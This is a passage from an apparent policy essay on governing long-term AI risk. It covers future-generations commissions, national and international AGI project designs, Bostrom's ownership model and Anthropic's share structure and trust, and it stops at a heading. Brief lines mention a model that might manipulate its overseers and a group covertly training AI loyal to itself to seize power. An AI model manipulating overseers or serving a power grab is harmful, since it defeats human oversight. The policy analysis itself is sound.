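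The Israeli commission's influence is easier to find in its advice than in decisions it demonstrably changed. *Institutional representation of future generations* (Fodor, 2013), a thesis based on interviews with people from four such bodies, reports that the commission's recommendations covered subjects including child welfare and a ban on human cloning. Critics told the commission that a country fighting for its survival was in no position to worry about the distant future. Members of the Israeli parliament closed it because of its cost and because they felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had mixed facts with moral judgements and so had taken over part of the legislators' role.

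In Hungary, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp ran an office that he described to Fodor as an environmental ombudsman's, with a name that gave it "a moral plus". Citizens complained to him mainly about urban planning and noise, and much of the office's work consisted of investigating present grievances rather than problems of the far future. Fülöp lost his powers when a new government with a two-thirds majority replaced the constitution and merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office. His role passed to a deputy who needs the general ombudsman's approval to act. The new constitution protects natural resources on behalf of future generations, but the official who could enforce that protection has less power than before.

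Wales offers the clearest case of a commissioner taking part in a major decision. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 came into force in April 2016. *Proof of evidence* (Howe, 2021) describes the statutory role of Sophie Howe, the Future Generations Commissioner, as encouraging public bodies, including the Welsh Government, to take greater account of the long-term effects of what they do. The government at that time wanted to build the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway around Newport. Howe's office concluded that the scheme lacked sufficient evidence about its long-term effects, including those on ecosystems and the economy (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Commissioner challenges £1bn M4 road*). The government told a public inquiry that her suggestion of a conflict with the Act was "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4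 relief road criticism*).

In June 2019 a new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the decision as brave and said that Howe had raised serious concerns about the plan. But Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is uncertain how much Howe influenced the decision. Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that Howe still had to arrange a meeting with the government about "fundamental differences" in how the two sides read the law.

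Howe's influence on routine rules may have mattered as much. Her office helped the government revise its guidance on appraising transport projects in 2018, and in 2021 the government paused all new road building. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales welcomed the pause but called progress under the guidance slow. The office has outlasted several First Ministers. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh parliament, lists the commissioner and the Auditor General as overseers of the Act.

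John and MacAskill conclude from Hungary and Israel that strong institutions for the future are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. Two closures are limited evidence for that, especially since Hungary's government was remaking the entire constitution and would probably have cut back a weaker office too. González-Ricoy identifies more general weaknesses. Most such bodies are created by ordinary statutes that a simple majority can repeal, and the people they serve can't protest because they are children or not yet born. He reports a suggestion that civil society groups should regularly take part in the work, which would give each body supporters with a reason to defend it.

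### Imaginary future generations

If few institutions for the future have kept much power, changing how people talk in existing institutions might be easier. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), the Japanese economists Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tested whether one person speaking for later generations can change a group's decision.

Participants formed groups of three, and the groups played one after another, each standing for a generation. Every group chose between two sums of money to share. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller one, the next group faced the same choice. A group therefore always gained 900 yen by taking the larger sum. Over five generations, groups that always did so would receive 3,600 + 2,700 + 1,800 + 900 + 0 = 9,000 yen in total, whereas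 groups that always took the smaller sum would receive 5 × 2,700 = 13,500 yen.

When the three members only discussed the choice, 28% of groups chose the smaller sum. In other groups, the experimenters asked one member to represent future generations, and 60% of those groups chose the smaller sum. The representative, like the other two members, was an ordinary participant with an equal vote and a share of the money.

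That is a large effect for such a simple measure, although a group dividing a few thousand yen doesn't have to please donors or worry that a rival party will exploit its restraint. The Japanese town of Yahaba tried something closer to real politics in 2015, when some residents in planning workshops played people living in 2060. They negotiated with groups representing the present, and more than half of the measures the two sides agreed on came from the residents representing 2060. However, the residents were advising on a town plan and didn't have to win an election on it.

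### Why an AI agency would not be a central bank

A more drastic remedy is to take some decisions away from politicians altogether. Independent central banks are the usual model, and the reason for them is time inconsistency. Surprise inflation can raise employment for a while, because wages that people have already agreed become cheaper for employers. In a simple version of a model that the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government tries to minimise a loss of

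½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is the value the government puts on the temporary jobs. Once wages are settled, πᵉ can't change, and the loss is smallest when π equals b. If b is 4, the government chooses 4% inflation. But workers can foresee this, so they bargain for wages that allow for 4%. Inflation is then no higher than expected, so it creates no additional jobs, and the loss is 8. With a believable promise of zero inflation, the loss would have been zero. A central bank that ministers can't overrule makes such a promise easier to believe.

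The evidence broadly fits the theory. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no visibly worse growth or unemployment. It is less clear that independence caused this. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial sector that dislikes inflation can produce both an independent bank and stable prices. After accounting for other differences between countries, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in poorer countries, a central bank's legal independence was a poor guide to inflation, and how often governments replaced its governor was a better one.

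An AI agency would have no agreed target comparable to a central bank's inflation target. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation. Statisticians publish the rate every month, and if it misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write to the finance minister to explain why. But a year without an AI catastrophe could mean either that the agency did its job or that the country was lucky. An agency that tolerated a 2% risk of catastrophe every year would still have an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

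Officials also have no special expertise in deciding how much risk is worth taking for faster cures or military strength. Similarly, González-Ricoy notes that courts have often left environmental decisions to legislatures because those decisions involve complex trade-offs and create winners and losers.

Insulating officials from elections does not make them patient either. González-Ricoy cites research suggesting that central bankers and judges are about as partisan as everyone else, and he points out that officials who can't be voted out are harder to punish for abandoning a long-term goal. In survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, handing decisions to an independent body had no observable effect on people's support for long-term investments, but binding rules on how politicians could use the money raised it.

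A narrow mandate would make an agency more legitimate but less able to respond to new information, and that ability is one of the main reasons to have an agency. For AI, a reasonable compromise might be to delegate only what officials can measure. For example, an agency could decide whether a developer's defences against model theft meet a published standard, while elected politicians decide how much catastrophic risk the country will accept.

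### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute resembles John and MacAskill's research institute, but it also tests the technology it writes about. The British government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers had given an initial £100 million earlier that year. Its staff, who include researchers from leading AI companies and universities, test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it built to run such tests.

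This work directly addresses government ignorance, because ministers no longer have to rely entirely on a company's description of what its model can do. It also fits John's later view that governments need technological expertise more than formal representatives of the future.

The institute does much less to counter other causes of short-termism. It belongs to a government department, and ministers can change its priorities. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrowing may have been sensible, but the kind of institute John and MacAskill recommend would have set its own agenda. They also suggest that such an institute be able to make legislators read and answer its reports, a power the British institute lacks.

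The institute can't force a developer to hand over a model or postpone a release. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so Riedel's worry about capture applies here. The institute may get less access to a company's next model if it embarrasses the company, and its researchers may hope to work there one day. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a planned bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. Parliament has passed no such law. Legal independence wouldn't guarantee the institute's survival, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows, but it would make it harder for ministers to suppress an unwelcome finding.

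### Which reforms could work in time

If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, a reform has to work within months to make a difference by then. Technical institutes can work that quickly. The British taskforce, for example, demonstrated results from its first tests within about half a year of being announced. Asking one person in a meeting to speak for later generations requires no legislation, but nobody has shown that it works on a cabinet under pressure from an AI race.

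Citizens' assemblies are slower. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, and voters removed the abortion ban 19 months later, in May 2018. A process of that length would finish too late for a milestone in 2027 but early enough for rules about what comes after it. Impact statements need a law, and Lord Bird's bill never became one. Officials then have to learn to write the statements. In Wales, four years passed between the Act and the decision on the motorway. An independent regulator would need a statute and time to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire.

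The upper house is too slow even for forecasts that place AGI much later. If a country created one in 2035 and reviewed its members' work 25 years after they took their seats, it would set the first pensions in 2060, ten years after the expert panel's median date for AGI. The members might still vote with that review in mind, but a pension might be a weak incentive if AGI had transformed the economy by then.

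A government unsure which forecast to believe could begin by giving its technical institute a legal right to examine models before release. At the same time, it could convene an assembly to consider how much risk the public is willing to accept, which testing cannot determine.

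## Government-run AI projects

Some people want the state to build AGI itself, or to direct whoever does. Officials would then make decisions that regulators usually learn about afterwards, such as how large a model to train, how many people to assign to safety and when to stop. Citizens' assemblies and testing institutes, by contrast, change how a government deals with AI that companies build. As far as is publicly known, no government has built a frontier model or directed its development, so the argument relies on untested proposals and the history of other large public projects.

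### Four designs

The usual model for a national AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The American government paid about $2 billion, owned the results and kept them secret, although companies such as DuPont built and ran many of its plants. A government that copied this model to build AGI could likewise hire existing AI companies.

A second model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, each has one vote on the council, and the laboratory publishes its findings. An AI project would find this openness hard to copy, because its findings could do more harm than those of particle physics. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) asks how a project with international staff could protect its models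 from spies. He also doubts that any CERN-style AI project governments would currently agree to could gain a commanding lead unless they also banned competing projects.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network, resembled a business. Its member countries were shareholders, and their votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it. MacAskill adapts this model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, and stop training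 frontier models outside the project.

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would get 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, 10% would be reserved for all countries that respect the limits on training, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

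The condition about founders is more important than it looks because the United States could reach a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies can buy some of the last 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition, so anyone who adopted the text as it stands might lose the main check on American power.

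A state can also gain control without setting up a project. In *soft nationalization*, a government gradually increases its power over private developers. It might station officials in their offices, require permission for large training runs, restrict whom they sell to, or appoint directors. Bostrom points out that the American government already controls defence companies such as Lockheed Martin quite closely without owning them, because it is their main customer, grants their staff security clearances and places inspectors in their factories.

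| Design | Owner | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | One state | Its taxpayers | The president, through officials | Whoever the state chooses |
| CERN | Member states jointly | Members, roughly by national income | A council with one vote per member | Everyone, through publication |
| Intelsat, in MacAskill's version | Countries and companies that hold equity | Investors, mostly states | Countries, with votes weighted by equity | Shareholders get profits, and countries in good standing get restricted access |
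| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders, perhaps with a state stake | Investors, customers and government contracts | Company boards, within limits that the government tightens | Customers the government permits |

### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a national project in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. In his account, the leading companies join more or less voluntarily, on terms like those between the Pentagon and its contractors, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He worried a great deal about Chinese spies, a concern that has some support from the RAND Corporation.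 According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), RAND found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

Funding is another reason a government project may find it easier than a company to delay a model. A company that holds back a model for six months still has to pay for its chips and explain the delay to investors. A government project has a public budget and no customers to lose, but it has to persuade legislators to renew that budget, which can be just as difficult.

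A merger would also end the race between domestic developers. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and ten months ahead of the best Chinese company. It can pause for two months before a rival overtakes it, but a project combining all the American developers could pause for ten months.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development, but explains how a centralised project might decide to stop. The project could apply one set of danger thresholds to all American frontier work, so no careless domestic competitor would gain by ignoring them. Within the country, this would prevent a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in which Anthropic promises least.

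Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a duty officer. While on duty, the officer would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

A board of technical experts, empowered by Congress, would vote at fixed checkpoints: before training, between its main phases, before staff use the model for their own research, and before it gets access to more systems. Work would continue only if a supermajority accepted a written case that the next step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

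She also warns that fear of foreign rivals could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began because physicists feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving for that reason. The people who could have stopped the project still had a war against Japan to win and a very expensive programme to justify.

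### The case against centralising

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very unclear.

Today, if a developer hid a dangerous result or trained its models to favour its own executives, its rivals would have the skill to notice and a reason to speak up. A single project would remove those rivals. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because nobody else would be selling better ones, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. The government would have only one project to deal with, so it and the developers would become more closely entangled. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and use it to take over the country.

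The designers could add protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians. Forethought considers these weaker than real competition, because a powerful project can drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. The history of the Manhattan Project supports this concern. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

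Centralising might also intensify the international race. In the earlier example, the merged American project can pause for ten months only if China carries on as before. But China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find a pause hard to explain to voters.

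The security argument for a single project is also weaker than it first appears. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is a more valuable target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead help several companies meet a high security standard.

The objection about power seems stronger than the one about racing because it doesn't require guessing how China would react. It applies most clearly to a national project. MacAskill shares the concern but tentatively favours an international project with physical and technical safeguards. His plan for Forethought would place half the data centres outside the United States, give leaders of every founding country switches that can shut the data centres down, and make it impossible to decrypt a finished model without the agreement of two-thirds of the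 founders. Nobody knows whether these safeguards would work against the United States, which would host the other half of the data centres. He also admits that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, which could cause it to fall behind or make dangerous mistakes.

### Do public projects outlast the governments that start them?

A public project can pursue long-term goals only if it continues after elections. Particle physics and nuclear fusion are useful tests of whether public projects can last this way, because their machines take decades to build and bring few benefits that politicians can show voters.

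| Project | Who pays | Cost | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas | The federal government, through yearly budgets, and the state of Texas | Estimate rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993 | Approved in 1987, cancelled in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | CERN's members under a treaty, with help from other countries | About 5 billion Swiss francs for the machine | Approved in December 1994, first beam in September 2008 |
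| ITER fusion reactor, France | The EU and six countries under a treaty, mostly by supplying parts | Estimate rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion | Treaty signed in 2006, start of research delayed from 2016 to 2034 |

The Super Collider would have smashed particles together in an 87-kilometre tunnel. Ronald Reagan approved it, George H. W. Bush continued it, and Bill Clinton asked Congress to keep it. Congress cancelled it in 1993 because its budget needed approval every year, which gave opponents repeated chances to end it. By then the estimated cost had more than doubled, the Cold War was over, and many members of Congress had promised to cut the deficit. The government had also counted on large foreign contributions, but other countries offered little for a machine they had not helped to plan.

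CERN's members pay into a common budget under a treaty, and a country that wants to stop paying has to leave the organisation. In 2001, when the Large Hadron Collider was found to cost about a fifth more than planned, CERN cut other work, borrowed money and delayed the machine's opening. The treaty was only part of the reason the project survived. CERN also put the collider in a tunnel dug for an earlier machine, which made it much cheaper than building from scratch, as the United States had tried to do with the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas.

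ITER's cost rose by even more than the Super Collider's, but the project survived. Despite the treaty, Congress gave ITER only about $11 million of the $160 million the White House had requested in the 2008 budget. The other members carried on, and the United States later resumed larger payments. Members supply most of their share as parts, so much of the money goes to their own industries, which then have a reason to defend the project at home. But engineers have to fit together parts from many countries, which has contributed to the delays.

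The funding arrangement therefore seems to matter, although three projects are too few to prove it. Under a treaty, one legislature can withhold its own share of the funding but can't easily end the whole project. However, a project can survive despite poor planning. An 18-year delay is tolerable for fusion, but it would move an AGI project's completion from 2028 to 2046.

Making an AI project hard to cancel can also make it hard to stop when it becomes dangerous, a problem that fusion projects don't have. A treaty for AGI would need to secure funding while making it easy to pause, for instance by letting a minority of members halt training but requiring a large majority to cut the budget.

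### Open Global Investment

Bostrom would leave development to companies. In his *Open Global Investment* (OGI) model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them, and the host government sets the safety rules. The host also promises not to seize the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them.

Much of Bostrom's case for OGI is that governments could adopt it immediately, because the current situation already resembles it, whereas a new international organisation could take years or decades to set up. OGI relies mostly on existing company and property law, it doesn't need large amounts of public money, and the people who run AI companies would probably prefer it to losing control of them. Its speed is a big advantage if AGI arrives within a few years, but a much smaller one if AGI arrives in 2050. Bostrom intends OGI only for the period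 before full superintelligence.

He also argues that OGI would include more people than a national project. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, and everyone else would own nothing in an American government project. He compares how unequal ownership would be using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for a national project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

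These figures show share ownership, which may be quite different from control of the company. Bostrom's example includes shares with one vote, ten votes and 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes per share, and everybody else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that his numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

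Wide ownership could still improve incentives. Shareholders would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so they might care about more than profit. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would also have slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it, though Bostrom does not expect such a stake to make China give up its own projects.

His strongest argument against nationalisation is that OGI creates "a kind of dual veto". A president who wanted to use AGI to stay in power would need the company's help, while executives who wanted to seize power would face a government that could shut them down. A nationalised project would lack this check because the government would control both the technology and the police.

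The veto works only while the company and the government remain separate, because each is less able to restrain the other when they work closely together. But Bostrom concedes that if AI improves very quickly, ordinary regulation will not keep up, and that effective oversight may require officials inside the company or even a public-private partnership.

The host government's promise is also time-inconsistent. A government can easily promise not to seize a company that is losing money, but it will be strongly tempted to do so once the company makes enormous profits or becomes vital to defence. Bostrom suggests commitment devices such as putting data centres abroad and giving a group of foreign countries the power to switch off those in the United States. But these devices could also obstruct a government that had a good reason to take over, and data centres abroad are harder for the host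 government to inspect or shut down.

OGI does little about commercial pressure. If several companies compete and one holds back a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead. Bostrom is neutral about whether there should be one company or several, and accepts that a single company could slow down more easily. But a single company with government backing would recreate much of the concentration of power that worries Forethought.

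### Where public programmes stand

The Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it has a different purpose. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

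The Genesis Mission's spending reflects that aim. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes grants for work such as a digital model of a fusion device and tools for designing enzymes. The mission will train some AI of its own. Myshatyn's *Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an "intelligence layer" that will learn from the national laboratories' data. But MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* lists models and computing platforms among industry's contributions, and nothing in these plans amounts to developing a frontier model.

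Genesis has the same weakness as the Super Collider, because it needs long-term support but depends on an executive order and yearly budgets. Its director, Darío Gil, calls it a "decade-long endeavor", so it has to last through at least two presidential elections. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models. However, both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly 2,000 times the amount in the Senate draft.

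Public programmes elsewhere are no closer to the frontier. In 2025 Switzerland's federal technology institutes and national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model. Training its largest version took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁷ at which MacAskill's treaty would require permission. The European Commission promised €20 billion that year for very large AI data centres and compared the plan to CERN, but companies and researchers would use the centres to build their own models.

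Some people now want governments to go much further and run AI themselves. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI, although Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses public ownership with national control of data, which private companies could also provide. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats demands for government control as a reaction that every major technology provokes.

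American policy has moved towards partial ownership instead. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth about $30 billion in total, and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of them untested. The largest chip deal gave the government 9.9% of Intel but no board seat.

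The US government could next take stakes in frontier AI developers. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered one such proposal. Trump has since told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A small stake without a board seat would give the government little power to steer a developer, and it could make the government a worse regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is like a referee who now has a personal stake in the teams. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company is reportedly seeking, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $7 billion on paper.

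## Company structures meant to protect a long-term mission

A safety rule that lowers an AI company's value costs every shareholder money, whether a government or a pension fund. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so the people who decide when to release a model have good reason to keep shareholders happy. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to weaken this influence. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and both let a body with a stated mission choose most or all of the directors. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rely instead on a founder with most of the votes.

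### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

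The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose a PBC can release a model now and earn $10 billion, or test it for another six months and earn $6 billion. Its directors could justify the tests by arguing that public safety was worth giving up $4 billion, or justify the release by arguing that hospitals and businesses need the model soon. A court would probably accept either explanation.

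Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom, because courts rarely question a delay that might protect the company's reputation and later profits. They risk losing in court when they admit to sacrificing shareholders' money for something else. The founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist did this when they adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's community culture. A Delaware court struck the defence down in 2010. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can argue openly for its mission, which matters most when a rich bidder would abandon that mission after buying the company.

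People harmed by a PBC can't sue it for failing to balance these interests, because the directors owe them no duty under this law. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's listing, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies and about 24,100 shares are enough. Many funds could afford that, but they would have to show that no sensible person could have struck the same balance, and winning might lower the value of their own shares.

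A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report or have it audited. Giving up PBC status is fairly easy. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote, but since 2020 board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes have been enough, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a PBC in Nevada, which has a similar law. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it.

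PBC law therefore lets directors make long-term choices but doesn't compel them to, so a great deal depends on who picks the directors.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Bercea (2026) calculates in *Anthropic IPO* that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other shares it has promised. It has five classes of common stock, three of which carry some kind of vote but no right to profits.

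| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
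| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The members of Founder LLC are seven of Anthropic's co-founders: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders own only about 5% of the company, going by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

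If outside investors unanimously support a proposal to publish more safety data but four founders oppose it, the proposal gets at most 49.9% of the votes and fails. Public shareholders can affect the outcome only when the founders can't form a majority. In that case, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so a proposal with 70% support among Class A votes would pass with 70% overall.

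The founders keep their 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many of their own they give away. They have pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, which will weaken their financial reason to put profit first but also leave them with the same power and less of their own money at risk.

The Class F share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* mentions "co-founders or their successors", so the share might outlast the founders' careers.

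When Anthropic's Class F share expires, its board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Only about a third of the directors would face election each year, so a hostile buyer would need longer to replace them. Most large American companies have switched to electing every director annually, which makes them more responsive to shareholders.

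### When the Trust has a majority

In late October 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees and an empty seat. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees are independent of management and investors, but if the company sometimes hires trustees, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

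Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they can remove a colleague by not re-electing her. Lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote in 2023 that the company could sue to enforce the Trust's purpose, and so could shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. They did not give this right to the public, whose long-term benefit is the Trust's purpose.

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. In practice, four founders can choose those three. Some accounts describe a different board, with three directors from the Trust, three from other shareholders and a seventh whom the Trust nominates but a committee must approve. The prospectus fits the four-to-three count better, because it gives the Trust authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. However,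 it says the Trust "generally" has this authority, which leaves room for exceptions.

Even with four seats, the Trust doesn't always have a working majority. In the table below, the directors the Trust elected favour delaying a model and the others favour releasing it, unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | Delay |
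| One of the Trust's seats empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| One of the Trust's directors has a conflict of interest and can't vote | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| One of the Trust's directors agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |
| One of the Trust's seats and one of the others empty | 3 | 2 | Delay |

A tie was a real possibility in 2026. Kingston, a business ethics professor, recounts that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. But one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. Loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter at that time let the chief executive break ties. Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote for about five months if the two groups of directors had disagreed. The Trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

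Directors whom the Trust elects owe the company the same duties as other directors and don't have to do what the trustees want. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but by then the company may have released a model they object to. To help them act sooner, the charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

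NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and has to elect directors who are willing to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trustees have no authority to run the company or set its strategy. They can give advice, but their main influence comes from choosing directors, and to choose well they need a good understanding of the company's safety problems.

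It is unclear whether they do. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance and not one for AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee has the same weakness. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience of deciding when a dangerous product is safe enough to sell may be useful, but both will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff for technical judgements.

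### Who can overrule the Trust

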